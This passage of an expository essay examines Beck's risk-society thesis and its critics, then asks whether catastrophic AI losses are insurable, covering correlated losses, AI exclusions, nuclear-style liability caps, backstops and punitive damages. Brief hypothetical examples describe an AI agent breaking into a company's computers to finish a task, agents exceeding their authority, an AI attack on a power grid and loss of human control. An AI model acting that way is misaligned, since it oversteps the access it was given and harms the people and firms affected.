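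Both sides can therefore find support in this episode. Private insurers did refuse cover, as Beck's test requires, and many came back only once the state had agreed to share their losses. But a boundary between two ages of history should not move because Congress passes a law. Nor did every insurer refuse, since some still sold cover at a high price.

The episode is more damaging to Beck's idea that the pillars fail together. Insurers had not calculated the probability of the attacks, but they still paid for much of the damage. Compensation can therefore work even when calculation has failed, provided that somebody has enough money to cover the loss.

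In Ericson and Doyle's account, insurers' decisions under uncertainty also made cover hard to get and created new forms of inequality and exclusion. The owner of a tall building in Manhattan, for example, might be unable to afford insurance when the owner of a warehouse in Nebraska could. A study of the insurers who stayed in the market, whom Beck overlooked, would be incomplete if it left out the customers they turned away.

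### Knowledge from simulated events

Insurers and officials who lack a record of past disasters can invent hypothetical ones and calculate their effects. Stephen Collier, an American scholar of planning, calls this "enactment". He distinguishes it from an older kind of social knowledge based on records of past events, such as Ewald's accident tables.

*Enacting catastrophe* (Collier, 2008) traces enactment to American civil defence in the late 1940s, when planners had to prepare for a nuclear attack on cities that had never suffered one. They could choose a target on a map, assume a bomb size, and estimate the damage at each distance from the explosion. They could then compare those estimates with the locations of houses, hospitals and power stations, and count what would be lost. Experts on natural hazards developed similar models in the 1960s and 1970s, and others later applied them to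 terrorism, including the question of how to divide federal money between places.

In a paper on the World Trade Center attack, the catastrophe-modelling firm RMS put the American property and casualty insurance industry's probable maximum loss from natural hazards at $53 billion for a 100-year return period and $69 billion for a 250-year one. This means a 1% chance of losing at least $53 billion in any given year, and a 0.4% chance of losing at least $69 billion. Nobody has even 250 years of insurance claims, so modellers have to simulate the years on a computer. In a simulation of 10,000 years, about 100 would have losses of at least $53 billion, and about 40 would have losses of at least $69 billion.

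RMS expected the loss from the attack to be about as large as most insurers had anticipated from hurricanes and earthquakes. The firm sells catastrophe models, so it had an interest in making catastrophes look manageable. Still, the comparison shows how an insurer can prepare for a large loss without foreseeing its cause.

A simulation estimates how often an event will happen and how much damage it will do, and the two estimates may not be equally reliable. For storms, engineers can test how strong a wind has to be to take off a roof, and meteorologists can estimate from wind records how often such winds occur. For terrorism, engineers can still estimate what a bomb would do to a building, but the number of bombs per year depends on attackers' plans. If one expert expects an attack once in 20 years and another once in 200, their expected annual losses differ tenfold even when they agree about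 the damage, and running the simulation more times will not settle the disagreement.

Collier maintains that enactment is nevertheless a coherent form of knowledge, not just the opinion of whoever is doing it. This argument is strongest when people use enactment to find weaknesses. *Vital Systems Security* (Collier and Lakoff, 2015) describes how planners came to see that modern life depends on linked systems such as electricity, transport and water. An exercise might reveal that a city's main hospital and its water pumps both rely on one substation. Officials can then install a generator without knowing how often substations fail.

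*The myth of preparedness*, in *Radical Philosophy*, describes archival knowledge of the past as being replaced by continual rehearsal of possible futures. This goes too far for natural hazards, because a storm model still needs weather records. Collier's *Climate change and insurance* introduces research on insurers who use such models for wind damage. A changing climate makes the old records less reliable. Insurers can still adjust them and test the result against the next few seasons, but nobody can test an estimate for nuclear war this way.

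### Two meanings of "calculable"

Dean's argument depends on the word "calculable", which has two senses. In the broad sense, an event is calculable if people can represent it in a scheme that helps them act, such as a list, a map or a social worker's file. In the narrow sense, it is calculable only if they can estimate its probability from frequencies. If a volcano has not erupted in recorded history, an eruption is calculable in the broad sense but may not be in the narrow one. An official can classify the volcano as "restless" and close the roads around it, but an insurer will learn little from that classification about what premium to charge a hotel on its slopes.

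The first conclusion, that there are no incalculable risks, follows if "calculable" has the broad meaning, because anything that people have turned into a risk is then calculable by definition. But Beck needs only the narrow meaning. In the abstract of *World Risk Society and Manufactured Uncertainties*, he contrasts "risks" that are "determinable with actuarial precision" and backed by insurance and monetary compensation with a new kind of threat, which he calls "manufactured uncertainties". Beck can therefore accept Dean's use of the word "risk" and restate his thesis, without contradicting Dean's premises, as the claim that some man-made dangers have consequences whose probability nobody can estimate from frequencies.

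Dean therefore equivocates when he uses the broad sense to reject a claim that Beck makes in the narrow one. Beck is partly to blame, because he keeps writing about "incalculable risks", and Mythen notices that he slips between calculable risks and hypothetical dangers. Dean's criticism of the phrase is fair, and it is useful in practice because people who hear that a risk is incalculable may conclude that nobody is managing it and not ask how officials do manage it.

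The second conclusion, that no age is defined by incalculable risk, is more persuasive, but the reasons are historical and do not come from Dean's definition. Industrial society did not rely on statistics alone, as the early fire insurers showed. In Culver and colleagues' collection, Uwe Lübken traces the origins of insurance to a contract between maritime traders in fourteenth-century Genoa, who are unlikely to have had precise figures for shipwrecks. He also points out that Beck's *Risk Society* ignored natural hazards, many of which people have made worse by building on floodplains and planting forests that burn easily. Lawrence Culver asks why the risk society should not include the Cold War, when many people expected nuclear war at any moment and schoolchildren practised hiding under their desks.

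Culver's example weakens Beck's dates more than it supports Dean. Beck's new period begins in about the mid-1970s, and a critic who starts it with the atomic bomb in 1945 still accepts that there was a change. Before 1945, no human decision could have destroyed most of civilisation in a day. The better conclusion is that people in every period have had statistics for some dangers and not for others, and that the worst dangers without statistics have become much larger.

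Ewald, one of the founders of the governmentality school, came close to Beck on this point. Aradau and van Munster quote his view that risk now tends to exceed what is insurable in two directions, towards the infinitely small, as with contaminated food, and the infinitely large, as with technological catastrophes. They accept that science has challenged insurance in this way, but insist that "infinity is not synonymous to incalculability" and study how governments act on such dangers anyway, often by taking precautions. They are right in the broad sense of "calculable", but the narrow sense requires knowing how probable a danger is, and a government can take precautions without knowing that.

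### Beck's later position

Beck moved somewhat closer to his critics' position. In the 2006 lecture, he distinguished risk from catastrophe and defined risk as the anticipation of catastrophe. A terrorist attack is a catastrophe, whereas the fear of the next one, with the searches and laws it prompts, is a risk. He added that people may feel compelled to act even if the world is objectively safer than before. Three years later, in *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*, he wrote that "there is no ontology of risk," meaning that risks do not exist independently of people, as things do.

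Taken alone, this sentence is close to Dean's claim that there is no risk in reality. But the same article describes modern threats as "objectively uncontrollable" and says that nobody can insure their "ultimate effects" any more. Aradau and van Munster complain that Beck still treats the danger as a fact and people's interpretations as merely an addition to it. Beck had once replied to such criticism by calling himself "both a realist and constructivist", and the two statements can be reconciled, since a reactor can melt down regardless of what people think of it, but people still decide which reactors, if any, to worry about.

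Beck also thought his critics neglected the question of who makes that decision. The people who create a risk are often not the ones who suffer from it, and those who create it usually have more say over what counts as dangerous. A company that runs a chemical works may call a 1 in 10,000 chance of an explosion negligible, but a family living next to it may disagree without disputing the figure. This is close to what governmentality scholars say about the choices behind a table. Beck had already made the point in his 1986 book, where he denied that risk was just probability multiplied by harm. Dean's portrait of him as a simple realist is therefore not quite accurate.

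Beck changed his position on insurance less. Aradau and van Munster report that he softened his claim that insuring against the worst case makes no sense, but still considered private insurance obsolete for future catastrophes such as terrorist attacks. In 2009 he extended the argument to the economy, arguing that no insurer can compensate millions of people for a worldwide recession. This is a stronger example than terrorism because a deep recession would cut the value of insurers' investments just as the claims arrived, whereas the attacks of 2001 left most of the world's insurers and their investments intact.

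Beck's best new argument was that terrorists act intentionally, whereas insurers treat accidents as a matter of chance. A terrorist may choose a target because the authorities thought an attack there improbable and left it unguarded. A low estimate of the risk can therefore make an attack more likely, which is not true of a mill fire. This is a good reason to distrust attack frequencies, but it also applies to burglary, which insurers have priced for well over a century. Burglars are numerous enough that their separate choices add up to a fairly steady rate, while attacks on the scale of 2001 are too few to do so.

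### A nuclear accident

Nuclear power was one of Beck's original examples, and it now has a longer record than when he wrote. Commercial reactors around the world have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). They have had three famous accidents in which fuel melted: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The crude rate is therefore

3 / 20,000 ≈ 1 in 6,700 per reactor-year

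With some 440 reactors, this rate would mean one such accident about every 15 years. But three accidents are too few for a precise estimate. If accidents occur independently at a constant rate, the usual 95% interval runs from about 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 32,000 per reactor-year. An operator will also object that Chernobyl was a Soviet design that nobody would build today, and that Fukushima stood on a coast exposed to tsunamis. Accepting both objections leaves only one accident from which to estimate the rate for a modern inland reactor.

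Reactor accidents are too rare to show how often they happen, but engineers can estimate the risk from the failure rates of a reactor's parts. Zinn and Taylor-Gooby name such technical risks as one of three main areas of statistical risk calculation, alongside insurance and the study of health hazards. If each of two backup generators fails to start once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000 attempts on average. At Fukushima the failures were not independent, because a single wave flooded nearly all the backup generators. Engineers can include such a wave in the calculation, but only if they think of it and someone estimates how often waves of that height arrive.

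Beck's claim about incalculability therefore needs narrowing even for a reactor. People can estimate the chance of a meltdown, though badly, from how often meltdowns have happened. The claim still holds for the worst imaginable accident, such as one that made a large capital city uninhabitable, because people have much less to go on for an accident that has never happened.

His insurance test does not measure this difference. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of Fukushima at 21.5 trillion yen, or about $190 billion. If every accident cost that much, the expected loss at the crude rate would be about $28 million per reactor-year, which the operator of a large reactor could probably afford. Insurers cover nuclear plants only up to a limit far below $190 billion. They would hesitate to go higher even if they knew the accident rate exactly, because one accident could bankrupt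 them long before they had collected enough premiums to cover it. Their refusal shows that the loss is too large for them, but not whether anyone can calculate its probability.

Dean's approach can still be used to study what people do about the reactor in the meantime. Inspectors grade its faults, engineers simulate a loss of power, and planners draw evacuation zones. In March 2011, Japanese officials ordered everyone within 20 kilometres of the Fukushima plant to leave, which moved tens of thousands of people. They had to choose that distance without any table of similar accidents, but their decision was still government through calculation in Dean's broad sense.

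## Insurability and catastrophic AI losses

An insurer may refuse to cover a nuclear plant or an AI model for several reasons. In *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982), Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for judging insurability, which is how far a loss meets the conditions under which an insurer can price it and pay for it. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied the criteria to generative AI (systems that produce text, images, code and other content) in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*. They wrote for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies.

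### Berliner's criteria

| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance and independently of one another | Errors can be systematic and affect many customers |
| Maximum possible loss | The worst event costs no more than the insurer can pay | A failure in health care or finance could be enormous |
| Average loss | A typical claim is moderate, and the insurer can estimate it | Claims vary widely, with few past cases |
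| Loss frequency | Enough similar customers have losses to show a rate | Firms use AI for very different tasks |
| Information asymmetry | Customers know little more about their risk than the insurer does | Insurers can rarely check how a firm uses its AI |
| Adequate premium | The price covers claims and costs, and customers can afford it | Uncertainty raises the price, which hurts small firms most |
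| Acceptable limits | The most the insurer will pay is enough to make cover worth buying | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover is consistent with society's values | Cover might protect firms that spread harmful content |
| Legality | The law permits the cover | Courts and legislators are still settling who is liable |

Losses can be random without being independent. Lightning strikes a house by chance, but if the fire spreads next door, the two houses' losses are connected.

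Information asymmetry leads to moral hazard, as when an insured company stops checking its chatbot's answers. It also leads to adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy. Suppose half of an insurer's customers have a 1% chance per year of losing $10,000, and the other half have a 5% chance. If the insurer cannot tell them apart, the fair premium for everyone is $300 a year. The safer customers have an expected loss of only $100, so many will leave. The insurer then has to raise the premium towards $500 to cover the claims of those who stay.

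Jia and colleagues also surveyed 600 people in six countries who help choose their companies' insurance. More than 90% wanted cover for generative AI, and demand was higher among firms that used it often or had already had a severe failure. The researchers see this as a possible sign of adverse selection. But frequent users have more to insure, and an insurer that knows how much a firm uses AI can set the firm's premium accordingly.

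In a summary of the report, Jia and colleagues single out the maximum loss, the average loss and information asymmetry as the main difficulties in insuring AI. They describe their ratings as subjective, and expect losses to become frequent enough in the medium term for insurers to estimate rates. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, presents the same ratings more as a finding that AI does not meet the criteria for insurability.

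CSIS argues that generative AI has no typical claim. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to fraudsters who imitated its executives, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims. These losses had different causes, though CSIS attributes them all to systems confidently generating false content. Arup's loss was a theft in which the AI did what the criminals wanted, and the copyright claims concerned books that Anthropic had collected for training. An insurer that sorted AI claims by type, as it already separates car crashes from warehouse fires, would find a narrower range of losses within each type but would still have very few claims of each.

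### What correlation does to a pool

When losses are independent, a larger pool makes the average loss more predictable. Correlation limits this benefit. Let *n* be the number of members, *s*² the variance of each member's loss (the square of its standard deviation), and *r* the correlation between any two members' losses. A loss to one member does not make a loss to another more likely if *r* is 0, and members always have their losses together if *r* is 1.

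The variance of the total loss contains *s*² once for each member, plus *r s*² for every ordered pair of different members:

*n s*² + *n*(*n* − 1) *r s*²

The average loss is the total divided by *n*, so its variance is the total's variance divided by *n*²:

variance of the average loss = *s*²/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) *r s*²

As the pool grows, *s*²/*n* shrinks towards zero, but the rest of the formula approaches *r s*² and stays there. For a 1% chance of losing 10,000, *s* is about 995. The standard deviation of the average loss is then:

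| Members | If *r* = 0 | If *r* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 243 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 223 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 222 |

The expected loss is 100 per customer in every case. If the correlation between customers' losses is only 0.05, an insurer with a million customers is no better protected against unusually high losses per customer than one with 20 customers whose losses are independent, because 1/0.05 = 20.

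A rare bad year can produce a correlation of this size. Suppose all the members use the same AI model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a serious flaw in it is discovered. Each member has about a 0.78% chance of a loss in an ordinary year and about 23% in a bad one. The overall chance is still 1%, and *r* is 0.05. A pool of 10,000 will have about 78 losses in an ordinary year and about 2,300 in a bad one. If each member pays a premium of 120, the insurer collects 1.2 million and owes about 23 million in the bad year, and doubling the pool would double both amounts.

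A ten-year record has about a 90% chance of containing no bad year. If it contains none, the insurer will see about 78 losses a year and wrongly conclude that its premium is more than adequate.

### One model, thousands of firms

An AI developer may supply the same model to a hospital, a bank and a recruitment agency. An insurer would normally want firms this different in the same pool, because few events harm all three. But they share any flaw in the model, and a faulty update can reach them all on the same day. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* compares an employee's bad email, which reaches one customer, with a bad chatbot answer, which may reach thousands.

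Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million caused by one company's AI agent. He doubts it could absorb a thousand losses at once from an AI provider's mistake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*.

Nobody knows how strongly losses are correlated among firms that use the same model. The correlation depends partly on what each firm does with the model, since an invented court case could ruin a lawyer's brief but would rarely matter to a shop. CSIS exaggerates when it describes a pool of such firms as "one large insured", which would require a correlation of 1. Ordinary software can also cause losses at many firms at once. In 2024, one faulty CrowdStrike security update crashed computers at companies around the world, and insurers still sell cover for computer failures and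 attacks. CSIS mentions this outage, yet it argues that AI differs from ordinary computing because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software.

An insurer can reduce the correlation by choosing customers that use different models. If four models are equally common in a pool of 10,000, only about a quarter of pairs of members share a model. If the models also fail independently, the standard deviation falls from 223 to about 112. In practice, there are only a few leading developers, and they train their models on much of the same text, so the failures may not be independent.

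### Exclusions

Most business policies were written without AI in mind and neither include nor exclude it by name. Insurers call this "silent" cover. Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is covered this way, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

In 2025 AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* quotes a Berkley exclusion that defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Read literally, this definition would include a company's email spam filter.

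Many American insurers use standard forms from Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. According to Verisk's description, reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), form CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy covering products and completed work. A furniture shop whose chatbot defames a competitor could lose its cover under either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48, but CG 40 48 would leave the shop's cover in place if the chatbot gave a visitor dangerous advice and she was hurt.

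Insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that regulators approved more than 80% of the requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. These figures don't show how often insurers use the exclusions, since an insurer may file the same form in many states without using it in any. AIG, for example, told regulators it had no plans to use its exclusions yet.

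When Bloomberg Law reported the filings, it still described the rollout as limited. Alana McMullin, a lawyer Jergler interviewed in July, expected nobody to know how widely insurers used the forms until customers renewed their policies. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by 13 November the exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies. None of these accounts gives the share of businesses that have lost cover.

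Some buyers are resisting AI exclusions. In October 2026 the head of insurance broking at Marsh, the largest global insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step". Marsh will advise clients to seek cover from other insurers if theirs impose such exclusions. Marsh represents buyers, so it has an interest in the dispute, but it is large enough to make exclusions expensive for insurers.

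### Stand-alone cover

Some insurers have begun to sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re's aiSure, available since 2018, insures against an AI system performing below an agreed level. Suppose a bank and the insurer agree that a mortgage-screening tool should make errors in no more than 2% of cases. If the tool makes 350 errors in 10,000 applications, it has exceeded the limit by 150, and the policy covers the resulting loss.

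An insurer can estimate an AI tool's error rate by testing the tool beforehand, which partly makes up for the lack of past claims. The tests reveal much less about a rare flaw that nobody has thought to look for.

Armilla, a specialist insurer, also tests models before it covers them. It does not cover anything related to medical diagnosis or any application focused on mental health, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). Another insurer, Cowbell, plans to offer a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that, from 1 January 2027, the policy will cover failures such as agents exceeding their authority or exposing data.

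The market for AI cover is small. PYMNTS reports limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. TechInformed's *Aon flags AI governance gaps as insurance scrutiny rises* summarises Aon's assessment that insurers have mainly changed policy wording and offered selective products, without creating a broad new class of cover. Chubb covers some AI incidents but excludes events that could cause widespread losses at the same time, so customers bear the correlated losses that a pool can't handle.

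Frontier AI developers can buy larger policies, but these are still small compared with the claims the developers face. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay to settle one copyright case.

In its 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that even the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the warning. Companies have reason to list every conceivable danger in such filings, because investors may sue over one they left out. But George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, also sees a shortage, and told the *Wall Street Journal* that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

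### Refusing a risk and proving it uninsurable

An insurer's refusal to price a risk does not prove that the risk is uninsurable. PYMNTS concludes only that insurers do not yet know what AI risks cost. Insurers may also exclude AI for commercial reasons, since they collect nothing extra when a standard policy covers it without mentioning it, but can sell the cover separately once they exclude it.

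Insurers came to cover cyberattacks gradually. They sold narrow policies with low limits in the late 1990s, excluded digital losses from their standard policies, and built a large separate market over about two decades. Beck treated insurers' refusal to cover a risk as a sign that society had passed a limit, and he would have had to withdraw that judgment for cyberattacks.

Cyber insurance is a weaker precedent for catastrophic AI losses. Insurers learned to price it from breaches that were costly but left them in business, but after a large enough AI catastrophe, there might be no insurers left to adjust their prices.

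CSIS argues that insurance has become the most important regulator of AI use in the United States, because many businesses effectively cannot do what they cannot insure. This is plausible for a small supplier whose customers demand proof of insurance, but much less true of OpenAI and Anthropic, which have kept operating with cover far below their possible liabilities.

An insurer that excludes AI losses also gives up a way to influence its customers. If it covers a company's AI, it can require tests and human checks in return, just as it can offer a discount for sprinklers. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a guest post on the OECD's AI website, recommends this approach and points to cyber insurers' security questionnaires. However, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose study CSIS discusses, found that cyber insurers largely competed on price and enforced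 their security requirements inconsistently. Competition may therefore stop insurers from using cover to govern their customers' conduct.

### Five points of failure

Insurance against an AI loss can fail because there is no loss history, losses are correlated, the loss exceeds the insurer's capital, money cannot repair the harm, or nobody survives to pay or claim. Extinction would involve all five problems, whereas some harms involve only one.

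| AI harm | No loss history | Correlation | Exceeds capital | Money cannot repair it | No survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's chatbot makes an error | Partly | No | No | Rarely | No |
| A flaw in a model used by thousands of firms | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Partly | No |
| An AI-run attack on a power grid | Yes | Yes | Probably, if the blackout is large and long | Partly | No |
| Lasting loss of human control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
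| Human extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Insurers have little history of AI losses to draw on. They can usually cover an ordinary chatbot error, and they are beginning to accumulate cases. American lawsuits related to generative AI had passed 700 by 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). But this record goes out of date quickly, because a developer may replace its model within months and the new one may make different mistakes. A house built in 1990, by contrast, burns much as it did then. Waiting for more claims will therefore help insurers less than it did with fire, and it will not help at all with a catastrophe that has never happened.

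**Correlation.** A flaw in a widely used model may cause thousands of modest losses that an insurer could pay one at a time. These losses are not independent, even if the insurer knows the flaw's probability exactly. The insurer could still cover them by holding enough capital for a year when they occur together. In the example above, it would need about 22 million beyond its premiums, or roughly 2,200 per member, each of whom pays a premium of 120.

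An AI catastrophe could cause a loss larger than the insurer's capital. If an AI system attacked a power grid and blacked out a large region for weeks, factories, shops and hospitals would all lose money at the same time. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. If the chance of such a catastrophe were 1 in 1,000 per year, the expected loss would be $100 million a year, which the largest developers could afford as a premium. But as with nuclear plants, the premiums would build up far too slowly to cover the damage, reaching only $1 billion in ten years.

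The same estimate puts the wider economic damage in the trillions. Much of that would come from insurers withdrawing cover, businesses using less AI and investors leaving the industry, rather than from what the attack itself would destroy.

**Harm that money cannot repair.** A long blackout would kill some hospital patients. Insurers can only pay money, as Ewald stressed, but if the rest of the economy is intact, that money can still cover the rent of a dead patient's children. After a regional blackout, people can use insurance money to buy generators and food from elsewhere. If production had collapsed everywhere, the same payments would mostly raise prices. If people had permanently lost control of their governments and armies to AI systems, they could not buy that control back.

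Insurance against human extinction would be useless even if everyone knew the probability of extinction, because no insurer or claimant would survive. Astronomers can estimate roughly how often very large asteroids hit the Earth, but nobody could use that estimate to insure humanity against being wiped out by one. Bloomberg Law similarly remarks that AI harm on a civilisational scale may make insurance largely irrelevant. An insurer could sell cover against extinction for a dollar, knowing it would never face a claim, so the price would not reflect how likely extinction is.

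## Backstops, catastrophe bonds and punitive damages

A company that does more damage than it can pay for goes bankrupt, and its victims bear the rest of the loss. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Because it can't lose more than its assets, it also has less reason to be careful. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing $100 billion of damage, and could remove the danger with a safeguard costing $50 million a year. The safeguard would prevent an expected $100 million of damage a year, twice its cost. But the developer can lose only $10 billion, an expected loss of $10 million a year, so it saves money by going without the safeguard.

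Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence of this effect from studies of environmental damage. Trout thinks Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a $20 billion bill, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. He thinks many start-ups could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might if investors supported them. When he wrote, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $2 billion. Reuters put it above $65 billion by the end of July 2026, so Anthropic's chances have probably improved. A loss of several trillion dollars would still bankrupt any of these companies.

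Reformers therefore want developers to pay something before a catastrophe, or to find someone else who can pay afterwards. Many draw on the example of nuclear power.

### The Price-Anderson Act

American utilities were reluctant to build nuclear plants in the 1950s without affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has extended to the end of 2065. Reactor owners must take on all liability for damage to the public, and after a severe release of radiation they give up most of their legal defences. In return, the Act caps what they owe. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives these amounts for an accident at a large reactor:

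| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The plant's insurers | $500 million per site |
| Shared payments | Owners of all 95 covered reactors | $158 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners | 5% more, or about $0.75 billion |
| Anything further | Whoever Congress decides | Not fixed |

The cap is the sum of the first three layers, about $16.3 billion. The owners make the shared payments only after an accident and pay at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full amount would take over six years.

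No American nuclear accident has yet led to claims exceeding the first layer of insurance. After Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families, some of whom returned the unspent money. Claims and legal costs eventually totaled about $71 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

The Fukushima accident would have exhausted every layer of compensation under the Price-Anderson Act. The Congressional Research Service cites more than $90 billion in damage to the public, and calculates that liability for an American accident involving three reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which recommends a similar structure for AI, describes the government as the third layer. For large reactors, this overstates the government's commitment, because the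 Act obliges Congress to consider further compensation but does not say where the money would come from.

Critics call the cap a subsidy. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) adds that pooling leaves an owner with no financial reason to consider the hazards of its own site. This is true of the shared payments, which are the same for a reactor on a fault line as for one on stable rock, but less so of the private insurance, because insurers add surcharges for plants that do badly in inspections.

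### Compulsory insurance for developers

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adapts the nuclear rules to what he calls critical AI occurrences, events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. The developer's liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove fault. It would be exclusive, so they would claim from the developer rather than from, for example, a hospital that used the model. It would also be capped, because insurers cannot price unlimited liability. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful.

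Developers would have to insure this liability. If the developer in the first example had full cover at a fair price, its premium would be $100 million a year without the safeguard and almost nothing with it, so it would buy the safeguard. But no insurer can offer $100 billion of cover. In his 2025 article, Trout suggests requiring about $2 billion or more.

At a fair price, $2 billion of cover would cost this developer only $2 million a year, too little to change its decision. Insurers would charge much more. After talking with them, Trout expects annual premiums of 6% to 10% of the cover, even for policies of a few hundred million dollars. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. The developer would then buy the safeguard if doing so cut its premium by more than about $40 million, but the insurer would have to be able to tell a good safeguard from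 a bad one.

Trout now thinks that judgment-proofness is not the main reason for compulsory insurance. He gives more weight to competition for customers and to overconfident founders, since the company that most underestimates a danger may also build fastest. A premium would make that company pay for the danger even if it underestimated it. His mandate would cover only the leading developers and specified catastrophes, and would bar "pure captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. If ordinary insurers refused to sell enough cover, the developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, or the government could force insurers to share the risk. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which might gain from the mandate, though he states that it did not fund the article.

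### Government as the last insurer

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop in stages. In the version it discusses, private insurers would pay the first $500 million or so of a catastrophic loss, an industry pool would pay the next tens of billions, and the federal government would cover losses beyond that. Before Congress approved this, officials would build a database of AI incidents and find out which losses insurers no longer cover. The law would also have to define the kind of model failure that counts, the size of loss required and the official who certifies it. CSIS points to the drug company Merck, which fought its insurers for years, with about $1.4 billion at stake, over whether a 2017 cyberattack was an act of war.

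An incident database would help insurers to price chatbot errors but not catastrophes, because it would contain none. An industry pool would also be harder to fund than the nuclear industry's. Splitting $20 billion among 95 reactors comes to about $210 million per reactor, while five AI developers would owe $4 billion each. If the catastrophe had frightened customers away from AI, the developers would have to pay just as their revenue was falling.

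CSIS argues that a backstop would cost nothing if no catastrophe occurred. But developers who expect the government to pay may take less care from the start. Trout (2024), however, observes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that no government can credibly promise to refuse help after a disaster. Developers therefore already have an implicit backstop, and an explicit one would at least let the government charge for it.

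Trout proposes a fee for each large training run. An agency would estimate the cost of various disasters, and experts would be surveyed regularly on how likely each one is. If the experts gave a model a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $100 million. The nuclear programme once based its indemnity fees on a plant's maximum power output, so the fees gave owners no reason to run their plants more safely.

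Developers would take part in the survey, although they have a reason to understate the danger. Trout would therefore pay respondents by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that prove more common than the respondents predicted:

score for an answer = ln(actual share giving it / predicted share giving it)

If respondents expect 10% of the group to choose "more than 1 in 10,000" and 20% do, that answer scores ln 2, or about 0.69. The full method also rewards respondents for accurately predicting the group's answers. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. Under the right conditions, the method gives experts a reason to report what they believe, though they may all be wrong.

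The fees would support safety research through quadratic funding, in which a project receives

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²

where each *c* is one developer's contribution. Four developers giving $1 million each would secure $16 million for a project, of which the government would add $12 million. A single developer giving $4 million would attract nothing extra. The formula therefore favours research that several companies find useful, which each might otherwise leave the others to fund.

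### Damages for a catastrophe that has not happened

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's actual loss, for harms related to an uninsurable risk.

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company's computers to finish a task and does $5 million of damage. The court finds that releasing the agent carried a 1 in 100 chance of an incident like this, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe with the same cause. In simplified form, the calculation is

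punitive damages = expected catastrophic loss / chance of the smaller harm = $100 million / 0.01 = $10 billion

Before the release, the developer therefore faced an expected bill of $100 million for the catastrophe, even though no court could make it pay after the catastrophe happened.

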